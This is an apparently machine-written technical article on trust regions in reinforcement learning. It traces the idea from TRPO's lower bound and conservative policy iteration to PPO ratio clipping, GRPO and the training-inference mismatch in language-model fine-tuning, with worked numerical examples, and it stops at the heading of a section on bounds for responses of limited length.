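# Old-Policy Trust Regions in Preference Optimisation: From TRPO to Language-Model Fine-Tuning

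## Background: training a language model on preferences

Preference optimisation is the stage of training in which a language model learns from judgements about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. A person or another model makes the judgement, and the training algorithm raises the probability of responses like the preferred one. The algorithm relies on samples and estimates from one version of the model, and these become less accurate as the model changes. A trust region is the range of changes from that version over which the estimates remain accurate enough to use. The term came to language-model training from reinforcement learning for simulated robots and Atari games, where *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO; Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) limited how far each update could move the model from its previous version. Language-model researchers have since applied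 the term to several other limits, which do not all serve the same purpose.

### A language model as a policy

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampler draws one token, appends it to the text, and repeats the process until the response is complete. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems by reward, calls a rule of this form a policy: in each state, it gives every possible action a probability. For a language model the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is then a product, which Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, write as

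$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(y_t\mid s_t),\qquad s_t=(x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. The same model is therefore a policy over both tokens and whole responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, says preference training usually treats it as a policy over whole responses, where the prompt is the only state, the complete response is a single action, and one reward covers all of it.

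Small changes in token probabilities compound over a response. If an update makes every token 1.1 times as probable as before, a 10-token response becomes about 2.6 times as probable and a 100-token response about 13,780 times as probable. These figures come from *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl* (Li, 2025), the documentation of a widely used training library.

### The usual order of training

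A language model first learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, a stage called pretraining. The resulting base model continues documents fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning, the model then trains on prompts paired with good responses and learns the format of an assistant. Training on preferences or other rewards begins after this stage.

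OpenAI's InstructGPT, the model behind the classic version of this recipe, followed that order on a small scale. According to Lambert, it used roughly 10,000 examples for supervised fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts with compared responses to train a model of human preferences, and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning against that model. The last two steps are together called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

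Some tasks need no human judge because a program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run code against tests. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, added a short stage of this kind after supervised fine-tuning on about a million examples and preference training on about a million pairs. DeepSeek-R1 then made training on checkable rewards the main stage. Several 2026 recipes train separate specialists, often ten or so, and then merge them by having the final model generate its own responses and learn to match the specialists' token probabilities on them. Recipes now have more stages, but nearly all still start the policy from a supervised model and then train it on rewards.

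### From comparisons to rewards

A reward is a number that expresses how good an action is. Comparisons supply no such number, only an order between two responses, so RLHF needs a rule that connects the two. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score $r$ and sets the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

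If two responses have rewards 2 and 1, the first wins with probability $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$. Rewards of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference enters the formula. The zero point of a reward scale is therefore arbitrary, and a positive score doesn't show that a response is good. In *OR Else*, Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) compared two training methods with average reward-model scores of 0.195 and 0.500, and interpreted the scores only relative to each other. If two single responses differed by that much, the higher-scoring one would be preferred about 58 per cent of the time.

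Engineers train a reward model to produce the scores. It is usually a language model whose output layer they replace with one that returns a single number. For each pair in the data, training minimises the loss $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$, where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ that of the rejected one. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred response scores 1 higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

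The formula assumes that judges place all responses to a prompt on one scale, so it cannot represent a group of people who on balance prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) question whether the model suits preference data, because statisticians built it for contests between players who meet repeatedly, whereas a preference dataset compares most responses with very few others. They do not reject the model, and they establish a convergence rate for Bradley-Terry reward models built on deep networks. A reward model is still an estimate fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and a policy that trains against it can start producing responses on which nobody has checked the reward model's accuracy.

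Some methods do not use a separate reward model. The best known, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), fits the policy directly to the preference pairs.

### Advantage

A raw reward does not show whether an action was a good choice, since on an easy prompt almost any response scores well. Reinforcement learning therefore uses the advantage, the amount by which an action beats the policy's average in the same state:

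$$A^{\pi}(s,a)=Q^{\pi}(s,a)-V^{\pi}(s).$$

Here $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the expected total reward from state $s$ when the policy $\pi$ chooses every action, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected total when the next action is $a$ and $\pi$ chooses every action after it. Suppose a model is about to name the capital of Australia. It gives probability 0.7 to "Canberra", which leads to a reward of 1, and 0.3 to "Sydney", which leads to a reward of 0. The expected reward is 0.7, so "Canberra" has an advantage of +0.3 and "Sydney" has an advantage of −0.7. These advantages sum to zero when weighted by the policy's probabilities, and this holds for any policy in any state.

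The superscript matters because an advantage is measured against the average reward of a particular policy. Once training has raised the probability of "Canberra" to 0.95, the old advantage of +0.3 overstates how much reward is left to gain.

Computing $V$ exactly would mean averaging over every possible continuation. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the 2017 successor to TRPO that became the standard method for RLHF, trains an additional network to estimate it. Another approach, which Qi and colleagues describe as typical for language models, requires less computation. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. If one response in four earns 1 and the others 0, the average is 0.25, so the successful response has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others −0.25. Every token in a response then receives that response's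 advantage. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a variant of PPO common in reasoning models, also divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

### On-policy, online and offline data

The behaviour policy is the policy that generated the responses in a training set, and it may differ from the policy being trained. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) classifies preference training by the relation between the two. Offline training uses a fixed dataset collected beforehand. Online training adds new responses from intermediate versions of the policy as it improves. On-policy training is online training in which the responses for every update come from the current policy. For example, a run of 625 updates is offline if data are collected only once, at the start, and on-policy if they are collected afresh for every update. With five rounds of collection, the run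 is online but mostly off-policy, because the policy keeps changing for 125 updates while the data stay the same.

Whether training is offline or on-policy affects results. Xu and colleagues trained a small Gemma model with DPO both ways, using equal amounts of preference data for summarisation, helpfulness and harmlessness. The model's outputs beat a human-written reference text in 77.2 per cent of cases overall after offline training, and in 88.3 per cent after on-policy training. The same automatic judge labelled the training pairs and scored the outputs, so part of the gain may reflect a closer fit to that judge.

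People who work on preference tuning use the term "on-policy" loosely. According to the *Definitions* appendix of Lambert's RLHF Book, they often apply it to data that came from the same model before preference training began. A fixed dataset of that sort is offline by Xu and colleagues' definition. Even training intended to be on-policy is seldom exactly so. Qi and colleagues point out that large systems generate text with one piece of software and compute updates with another, and the two can assign different probabilities to the same token from identical parameters. Systems also split each batch of responses into several updates, and only the first starts from the policy that generated the responses.

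### Two measures of distance between policies

Limiting how far a policy moves requires a measure of distance from some fixed policy, the anchor. Two measures recur throughout the literature. For probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same tokens, total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_i|P_i-Q_i|,$$

which is the amount of probability that one would have to move to turn $P$ into $Q$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, taken under the first distribution:

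$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i P_i\log\frac{P_i}{Q_i}.$$

Both are zero when the distributions are equal. Take a vocabulary of three tokens, with an anchor that gives them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, and a trained policy that gives them 0.80, 0.10 and 0.10. With natural logarithms the contributions are:

| Token | Anchor | Trained | Absolute difference | Term in KL(anchor ‖ trained) | Term in KL(trained ‖ anchor) |
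|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.1060 | −0.0942 |
| B | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 | −0.0095 | 0.0105 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | −0.0230 | 0.2303 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.0735 | 0.1466 |

The total variation distance is half of 0.20, or 0.10, in either order. The KL divergence is 0.0735 when averaged under the anchor and 0.1466 when averaged under the trained policy. Token C causes most of this gap. Its probability rose from 0.01 to 0.10, so its large log-ratio gets ten times as much weight in the average under the trained policy.

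Both directions are in use. TRPO limits the divergence with the old policy first. The standard objective of RLHF puts the trained policy first; in the form that *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes, training seeks high reward at a small distance from an initial policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the supervised fine-tuned model:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

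The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strongly the objective penalises the trained policy for moving away from the initial model. Because the trained policy is the first argument of the KL divergence, the penalty is heaviest on responses that the initial model would almost never have written.

Pinsker's inequality links the two measures:

$$D_{\mathrm{TV}}(P,Q)^2\le\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q).$$

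In the example, a KL divergence of 0.0735 guarantees a total variation of at most 0.19, and the true value is 0.10. Schulman and colleagues used a looser version of the inequality without the factor of one half, which gives a bound of 0.27. *Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) cites the inequality for its usual purpose, to justify limiting KL divergence where the theory calls for a limit on total variation. A small total variation does not guarantee a small KL divergence. If the trained policy had only moved token C's entire probability of 0.01 to token A, total variation would be 0.01, but the KL divergence with the anchor as the first argument would be infinite, because the trained policy could no longer produce a token that the anchor sometimes does.

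### Three policies called an anchor

With either measure, the distance is in practice taken from one of three policies. The old policy is the trained policy as it stood when the current round of updates began, and it is used to limit how far that round can move the policy. The behaviour policy generated the responses, and the algorithm uses its probabilities to correct for data that the current policy did not generate. The reference policy is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, and it is used throughout the run to keep the trained policy near a model whose behaviour is already acceptable.

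GRPO's objective, as *ETR* (2026) lays it out, limits the step away from the old policy in one term and penalises distance from the reference policy in another. The old policy also generates the training data. In *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021) separated the old policy's two roles in PPO and trained on deliberately outdated data from 16 video-game environments. Even slightly stale data hurt performance when one policy filled both roles, but performance held up until the data were around eight rounds old when they used the policy that generated the data to correct for the mismatch with the current policy, and a recent policy to limit the step.

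Inconsistent terminology obscures the differences between these policies. *Expanding the Action Space of LLMs to Reason Beyond Language* (2025) calls the old policy the "reference policy", although its method also has a separate reference model. Li's documentation likewise describes the old policy as the reference for PPO's limit. The meaning of "trust region" also varies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) applies the phrase to the penalty toward a fixed reference policy. *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) applies it to a reference policy that is updated during training, and Xu and colleagues apply it to a region around the behaviour policy. Schulman and colleagues proved their result for a step away from the old policy, with estimates made at that policy. A limit around a different policy may share only the name, and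 whether their argument supports it is a separate question for each method.

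## Why TRPO limits each update to the neighbourhood of the old policy

In each training round, TRPO uses data from the current (old) policy to estimate how well other policies would perform, then moves to one with a higher estimate. These estimates are reliable only near the old policy, so a large step can lower performance even though the estimate rises. Schulman and colleagues worked out how large a step can be before this becomes possible. They started from an exact formula that Kakade and Langford (2002) had used in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* to analyse learning from imperfect estimates.

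### The performance difference identity

The formula compares the performance of two policies. A policy's performance $J(\pi)$ is its expected total reward, where a reward that arrives after $t$ steps counts for $\gamma^t$ of its value. The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma=0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts for 37 per cent of its value. For any new policy $\pi$ and old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$,

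$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})=\sum_s \rho_{\pi}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a).$$

Here $\rho_\pi(s)$ is the expected number of times the new policy visits state $s$, with a visit at step $t$ weighted by $\gamma^t$. The inner sum is the new policy's average advantage over the old policy in that state.

The proof adds up the advantages along a trajectory that the new policy produces. On average, an action's advantage equals the immediate reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. Each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. This leaves the new policy's total reward minus the old policy's expected total reward from the start. Proofs of steady improvement still use this identity, including one in *Towards Better Training Signal* (2026).

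If the new policy's average advantage is zero or positive in every state, performance cannot fall, no matter how often the policy visits each state. Exact policy iteration meets this condition by choosing the action with the highest advantage in every state. But when advantages are estimated, the average will almost always be negative in some states. Whether performance improves then depends on how often the new policy visits those states.

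The training data do not contain that information, because they record only the states that the old policy visited. Measuring $\rho_\pi$ would require new data from each candidate policy, and there are infinitely many candidates. *Cautious Policy Programming* (2021) calls direct use of the identity intractable for this reason. In a language model, for example, the state includes the text so far, so an update that changes the early tokens of a response also changes which partial responses the model later continues.

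### The surrogate objective

The solution is to use the old policy's visits in place of the new policy's. This gives the surrogate objective

$$L(\pi)=J(\pi_{\text{old}})+\sum_s \rho_{\text{old}}(s)\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi_{\text{old}}}(s,a),$$

which the algorithm can estimate from data it already has. *Safe Policy Iteration* gives the reasoning behind the substitution: one policy's action values are a good guide to another policy's performance when the two visit similar states, and similar policies do.

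A small example shows how the surrogate goes wrong. Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 if it chooses the right method for a problem and then carries it out correctly, and 0 otherwise. It chooses the right method with probability $p=0.5$, and then carries it out correctly with probability $q=0.5$, so its performance is 0.25. An update changes these probabilities to $p'$ and $q'$. Without discounting, the surrogate and the true performance are

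$$L=pq+(p'-p)\,q+p\,(q'-q),\qquad J=p'q'=L+(p'-p)(q'-q).$$

The surrogate weights the change in execution by how often the old policy reached that stage. It therefore leaves out the product of the two changes. Both probabilities depend on the same parameters, so an update may raise one and lower the other:

| Update | $p'$ | $q'$ | Surrogate | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.2500 |
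| Large | 0.80 | 0.220 | 0.260 | 0.1760 |
| One tenth as large | 0.53 | 0.472 | 0.251 | 0.2502 |

The large update seriously reduces true performance, even though the predicted gain is positive. An update one tenth as large has one tenth of the predicted gain but only one hundredth of the error, 0.00084 instead of 0.084, so it improves true performance.

In general, the surrogate $L$ and the true performance $J$ have equal values and equal gradients at the old policy, so any sufficiently small step that raises $L$ also raises $J$. Finding how small the step must be requires a bound on the error in $L$, which the gradients alone do not provide.

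### Conservative policy iteration

Kakade and Langford obtained such a bound for one kind of update. Their starting point was the weakness of greedy methods, which switch entirely to the actions that look best. If the estimated values are wrong by up to some amount, a greedy switch can lower performance by up to $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that amount, or 198 times at $\gamma=0.99$. Their conservative policy iteration instead mixes the greedy policy $\pi'$ into the old one:

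$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

At each step the new policy acts greedily with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise acts as before. When $\alpha$ is small, it mostly visits states that the old policy also visits. The surrogate's error is then at most a constant times $\alpha^2$, and Kakade and Langford used this bound to calculate a safe $\alpha$. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, performance is on the same scale, and the greedy policy has an average advantage of 0.1 over the states that the old policy visits. At $\gamma=0.99$ their formula gives $\alpha=0.00025$, so the new policy acts greedily about once in 4,000 steps. The guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

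Steady improvement does not guarantee a good final policy. The algorithm stops when no policy has a large advantage averaged across the states the current policy visits, but large advantages may remain in states it seldom reaches. In a two-state example, Kakade and Langford showed that ordinary gradient ascent reduced the share of time spent in one state from 0.2 to $10^{-7}$, leaving almost no data for learning how to act there. They therefore assumed that training could start from a broad range of states.

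Mixtures are also awkward for neural networks, because the new policy blends several networks instead of being one network with new parameters. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) continues this line of work for approximate value functions. Its mixture weight accounts for how inconsistent the approximate values are with one another.

### TRPO's lower bound

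Schulman and colleagues extended the result from mixtures to any pair of policies that choose actions at random. Their bound is

$$J(\pi)\;\ge\;L(\pi)-C\,D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi),\qquad C=\frac{4\epsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state, and $D^{\max}_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence in the state where it is greatest.

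The main proof runs the two policies from the same random seed, so that they choose the same action as often as possible. If their total variation distance is at most $\alpha$ in every state, they can agree at each step with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Until they disagree, they are in the same state, and the surrogate correctly counts the advantage of the first different action. An error requires a second disagreement, in a state that the old policy might not have reached. The probability of two disagreements is of order $\alpha^2$, and summing over all steps gives an error of at most $4\epsilon\gamma\alpha^2/(1-\gamma)^2$. Pinsker's inequality then replaces $\alpha^2$ with the KL divergence. The factor $(1-\gamma)^2$ appears because roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps matter, and each has a similar number of earlier steps at which the policies could have disagreed.

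Let $M(\pi)$ stand for the right-hand side of the bound. At the old policy the divergence is zero and the surrogate is exact, so $M(\pi_{\text{old}})=J(\pi_{\text{old}})$. If $\pi_{\text{new}}$ maximises $M$, then

$$J(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge M(\pi_{\text{new}})\ge M(\pi_{\text{old}})=J(\pi_{\text{old}}).$$

Performance therefore cannot fall, and the same argument applies in each round. The final equality holds because the anchor, the policy from which the algorithm measures divergence, is also the policy at which it computes the surrogate and begins the round.

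The guarantee still allows the policy to improve, because the penalty is second order in the step size. Suppose moving a small distance $x$ in some direction raises the surrogate by $gx$. KL divergence grows with the square of a small step, so the penalty is about $cx^2$ for some constant $c$. The net gain $gx-cx^2$ is positive for $0<x<g/c$ and reaches its maximum of $g^2/4c$ at $x=g/2c$. A larger $C$ increases $c$, which shortens the guaranteed step but does not eliminate it. The argument provides no improving step only where the surrogate has no upward slope in any direction.

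### How small the guaranteed steps are

With $\gamma=0.99$ and a largest advantage of 1,

$$C=\frac{4\times1\times0.99}{0.01^2}=39{,}600.$$

Schulman and colleagues used a KL limit of 0.01 in their experiments. If the divergence in the worst state were 0.01, the penalty would be 396. The surrogate could rise by at most about 14, because the discounted visits add up to 100 and a divergence of 0.01 limits the average advantage in any state to about 0.14. Even in the most favourable case, the bound can guarantee an improvement only if the divergence is below about 0.000013, which is nearly 800 times smaller than the experimental limit. An update that small can move at most about 0.25 per cent of the probability in any state.

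The constant also depends heavily on the discount factor. It is 360 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 4 million at $\gamma=0.999$. At $\gamma=1$ it is infinite, so language-model training without discounting needs a separate bound for responses of limited length.

### The practical algorithm

TRPO keeps the surrogate but replaces the penalty with a fixed limit $\delta$ on the average divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\;L(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho_{\text{old}}}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s))\big]\le\delta.$$

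One round has four steps:

1. The current policy collects data. In the "single path" version it runs complete trajectories and adds up the rewards that follow each action. In the "vine" version it returns to selected states and tries several actions from each, which gives less noisy comparisons but requires a simulator that can restart from any state.
2. The algorithm estimates the surrogate for other policies by multiplying each sampled action's value by the probability ratio $\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)$, the quantity that PPO later clipped.
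3. It approximates the surrogate as linear in the parameters and the KL divergence as quadratic, then finds the best direction with the conjugate gradient method. This method avoids storing a matrix with one row and one column for every parameter. Schulman and colleagues found that ten iterations were enough, with a tenth of the data used for the divergence calculations.
4. It computes the longest step that the quadratic approximation allows. It then checks the surrogate and the divergence without these approximations, and shortens the step until the surrogate improves and the divergence is within the limit.

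Switching from a penalty to a fixed limit weakens the guarantee the most. The algorithm accepts any policy within the limit that has a higher surrogate, even if the lower bound on that policy's performance is far below current performance. Schulman and colleagues made the switch because the theoretical penalty produced tiny steps and they found it hard to choose a smaller coefficient that worked reliably.

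TRPO constrains the average divergence across states because a separate constraint for each state would be impractical. However, an average of 0.01 permits a divergence of 1 in states that make up 1 per cent of visits. The original bound depends on the largest divergence in any state, so it no longer applies when the algorithm measures only the average.

The conjugate gradient method takes much less computation. The proof requires only a policy where $M$ is no lower than at the start, not the exact maximum, so an approximate search direction mainly reduces how much the policy improves in that round. The line search in the last step makes up for some of the approximation error. Without it, Schulman and colleagues saw occasional large steps that caused a catastrophic loss of performance. But the line search can check only the estimated surrogate, so it accepts a step whose apparent gain is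 due to noise. The theory behind TRPO assumes exact advantages, whereas Kakade and Langford accounted for sampling error by collecting enough data for their guarantee to hold with high probability.

*Mirror Learning* (2022) accordingly describes both TRPO and PPO as heuristics that give up theoretical guarantees in exchange for practicality.

### A bound for the average divergence

Two years after TRPO, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, proved a bound that uses the average. They wanted to train simulated robots under safety constraints and needed a limit on how badly one update could go. Their result is

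$$J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{old}})\;\ge\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_{\text{old}}}\!\left[\bar A(s)-\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\,D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)\right].$$

Here $d_{\text{old}}$ is the old policy's distribution of state visits, scaled to sum to 1. $\bar A(s)$ is the new policy's average advantage in state $s$, $\epsilon_\pi$ is the largest absolute value of $\bar A(s)$ over all states, and $D_{\mathrm{TV}}(s)$ is the total variation distance between the two policies in state $s$. The proof shows that the distribution of visited states shifts by at most $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the average distance between the policies. Policy changes in rarely visited states therefore add little to the distance term, though they can still raise $\epsilon_\pi$.

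The penalty is second order in the distance between the old and new policies, because it multiplies that distance by $\epsilon_\pi$, which also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one. Replacing $\epsilon_\pi$ with the fixed largest advantage would make the penalty at least 99 times any possible gain at $\gamma=0.99$, so the bound would never guarantee an improvement.

For a trust-region update with limit $\delta$, Achiam and colleagues derived a worst-case loss of

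$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon_\pi}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Their trust region reverses TRPO's order of policies in the KL divergence, but the result covers both orders because it rests on total variation.

The worst-case bound is very loose at TRPO's settings. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.99$, it allows a loss of about $1{,}400\,\epsilon_\pi$, although the performance difference identity already rules out any loss greater than $\epsilon_\pi/(1-\gamma)$, which is $100\,\epsilon_\pi$. The worst-case bound is tighter than this only when $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. It justifies measuring the average divergence and shows that the possible loss goes to zero as $\delta$ does, but it does not explain why steps of 0.01 work.

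The guarantee also applies to a single step on a fixed dataset if the step starts from the policy that generated the data. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021) makes this point for methods that improve on the behaviour policy only once. It reports no similar guarantee for methods that take repeated steps on the same data and must evaluate each new policy without running it.

### Natural gradient and mirror descent

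TRPO's third step computes the natural gradient direction, $F^{-1}\nabla J$, which Kakade (2001) had proposed in *A Natural Policy Gradient*. Kakade measured a step by how much it changes the action probabilities, because equal changes in the parameters can have very unequal effects on behaviour. This measure uses the Fisher information matrix $F$, which also gives the quadratic approximation to the KL divergence. In Tetris, Kakade found large gains over the ordinary gradient and no sign of the collapse that greedy policy iteration had suffered after early success. The classic natural gradient method multiplies the direction by a fixed step size, while TRPO sets the length of each step from the KL limit and checks the result.

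Mirror descent is an optimisation method that maximises a linear approximation of the objective minus a penalty for distance from the current point. If that distance is the KL divergence, the update closely resembles TRPO's. Neu, Gómez and Jonsson (2017), in *A Unified View of Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, used this connection to argue that an exact version of TRPO converges to the optimal policy. This is stronger than steady improvement, which can level off at a poor policy. The result applies to a finite problem with exact values, and to a KL penalty with the new policy as the first argument, the reverse of TRPO's order. Tomar, Shani and colleagues (2020), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimization*, cite a convergence rate for mirror-descent updates in the tabular case, where every state has its own adjustable probabilities. After $K$ updates, the gap to optimal performance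 is of order $1/\sqrt{K}$.

### Experiments

Schulman and colleagues first tested TRPO on simulated robots learning to swim, hop and walk, and on the simpler task of balancing a pole on a cart. The robots' policies were small neural networks with between 364 and 8,206 parameters. Each trained for 200 rounds, with 50,000 simulation steps per round for the swimmer and a million for the hopper and walker. All these tests used a discount factor of 0.99 and a KL limit of 0.01, and each learning curve was the average of five runs.

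Both versions of TRPO solved every task and found the best solutions. The natural gradient with a fixed step size did well on the cart and the swimmer, but it never learned to make the hopper or walker move forward, even with the best of a range of step sizes. Single-path TRPO uses essentially the same direction as the natural gradient, so the difference in their results is good evidence for controlling the length of each step. Two gradient-free methods, the cross-entropy method and covariance matrix adaptation, performed poorly on the larger problems.

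There is much less evidence comparing average and maximum divergence. The maximum version was feasible only on the cart, with a linear policy of six parameters. It learned somewhat more slowly than standard TRPO, and Schulman and colleagues concluded that the two constraints have similar effects. The main danger of using an average is that the policy can change drastically in rare states while barely changing elsewhere. A six-parameter policy has little freedom to do this, so the experiment hardly tests that danger.

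In the Atari experiments, a network with 33,500 parameters learned seven games from screen images. Training took 500 rounds, or about 30 hours on a 16-core computer. The researchers compared TRPO with published scores for deep Q-learning, which learns action values, and for UCC-I, which trains a network to imitate a search algorithm.

| Game | Human | Deep Q-learning | UCC-I | TRPO, single path | TRPO, vine |
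|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 7,456 | 4,092 | 5,702 | 1,425.2 | 859.5 |
| Breakout | 31.0 | 168.0 | 380 | 10.8 | 34.2 |
| Enduro | 368 | 470 | 741 | 534.6 | 430.8 |
| Pong | −3.0 | 20.0 | 21 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Q*bert | 18,900 | 1,952 | 20,025 | 1,973.5 | 7,732.5 |
| Seaquest | 28,010 | 1,705 | 2,995 | 1,908.6 | 788.4 |
| Space Invaders | 3,690 | 581 | 692 | 568.4 | 450.2 |

The better TRPO version beat deep Q-learning on four games, and UCC-I scored highest among the algorithms on all seven. Each TRPO score comes from a single run, and results varied substantially between runs, so small differences in score are weak evidence that one method is better. The experiment shows that one general method could handle both robots and games, but it does not isolate the effect of the trust region.

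Tomar and colleagues later tested whether the hard limit was necessary. They replaced it with a KL penalty toward the old policy, which was weakest at the start of training and grew stronger later. They took several gradient steps per round because the penalty's gradient is zero at the old policy, so it would have had no effect on a single step. On simulated control tasks, this method performed as well as TRPO or better. TRPO consistently outperformed PPO, both in their basic forms and with the usual implementation refinements. A hard limit was therefore not essential to good performance on these tasks, although every method in the comparison still restrained movement away from the old policy.

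## How language-model training enforces the limit: ratio clipping and divergence thresholds

TRPO requires too much computation for models with billions of parameters because each update needs conjugate-gradient calculations and a line search. PPO keeps the surrogate objective but replaces the limit on KL divergence with ratio clipping, which works with ordinary gradient steps. For each sampled token, PPO divides the current probability by the old policy's, and changing the probability by more than a fixed percentage doesn't increase the objective any further. Most reinforcement learning on language models still uses ratio clipping or a close variant. Since 2025, several research groups have argued that it restricts the wrong tokens.

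### PPO's clipped objective

PPO maximises the average, over sampled tokens, of

$$\min\big(r_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big),\qquad r_t=\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\hat A_t$ is the estimated advantage, and the clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. A typical $\epsilon$ is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Inside the range the two terms are equal and the token contributes its normal gradient. Outside it, the result depends on the sign of the advantage:

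| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Zero |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | Raises the probability |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 | Zero |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 | Lowers the probability |

In the first row, training has already made a good token 50 per cent more probable, and further increases no longer raise the objective. In the second, the probability of a good token has halved, so the gradient still pushes it back up. The rows for a bad token show the same pattern with the directions reversed. In *Predictive Divergence Masks for LLM RL*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) describe this as two tests. PPO discards a token's gradient only if the policy has already moved too far and the update would move it further.

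Even with clipping, a single large step can move a token's ratio from well inside the range to far outside it, and PPO has no equivalent of TRPO's line search to shorten such a step. Once the ratio is outside, the token's own gradient is zero, but gradients from other tokens change the same parameters and can push the ratio further out.

GRPO applies the same rule to its group-averaged advantages. Because all tokens in a response share one advantage, clipping can stop updates only at the upper end of the range if the response scored above average, and only at the lower end if it scored below. GRPO's penalty toward a reference policy is separate from clipping. DAPO, an open training system from 2025, raised the upper end to 1.28 and left the lower at 0.8. This change, called Clip-Higher, lets tokens in above-average responses become more probable before clipping stops their updates.

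### When clipping has an effect

If training takes one gradient step on fresh data, the current policy is still the old policy, so every ratio is 1 and clipping does nothing. Clipping matters when training takes several steps on one batch, as in the largest runs by Qi and colleagues, which made eight updates for each batch of 256 prompts. It also matters when the data are stale. Many systems keep generating text while training continues, so the responses come from parameters several updates old.

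A further cause is the training-inference mismatch, in which the text-generating software and the training software compute different probabilities for the same token. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces it to different number formats and different orders of addition, which matter because computers round after each operation. The effect is largest in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, or experts. A tiny rounding difference can change which experts a token passes through, and its probability may then jump between 0.001 and 0.9.

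Suppose the generating software gave a sampled token a probability of 0.001 and the training software gives it 0.9. The ratio is 900 before any learning has taken place. If the response has a negative advantage, the last row of the table applies, so PPO leaves the gradient active and multiplies it by 900. PPO then updates the model as if learning had made a bad token much too probable, although the ratio is large only because the two programs compute different probabilities.

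### A bound for responses of limited length

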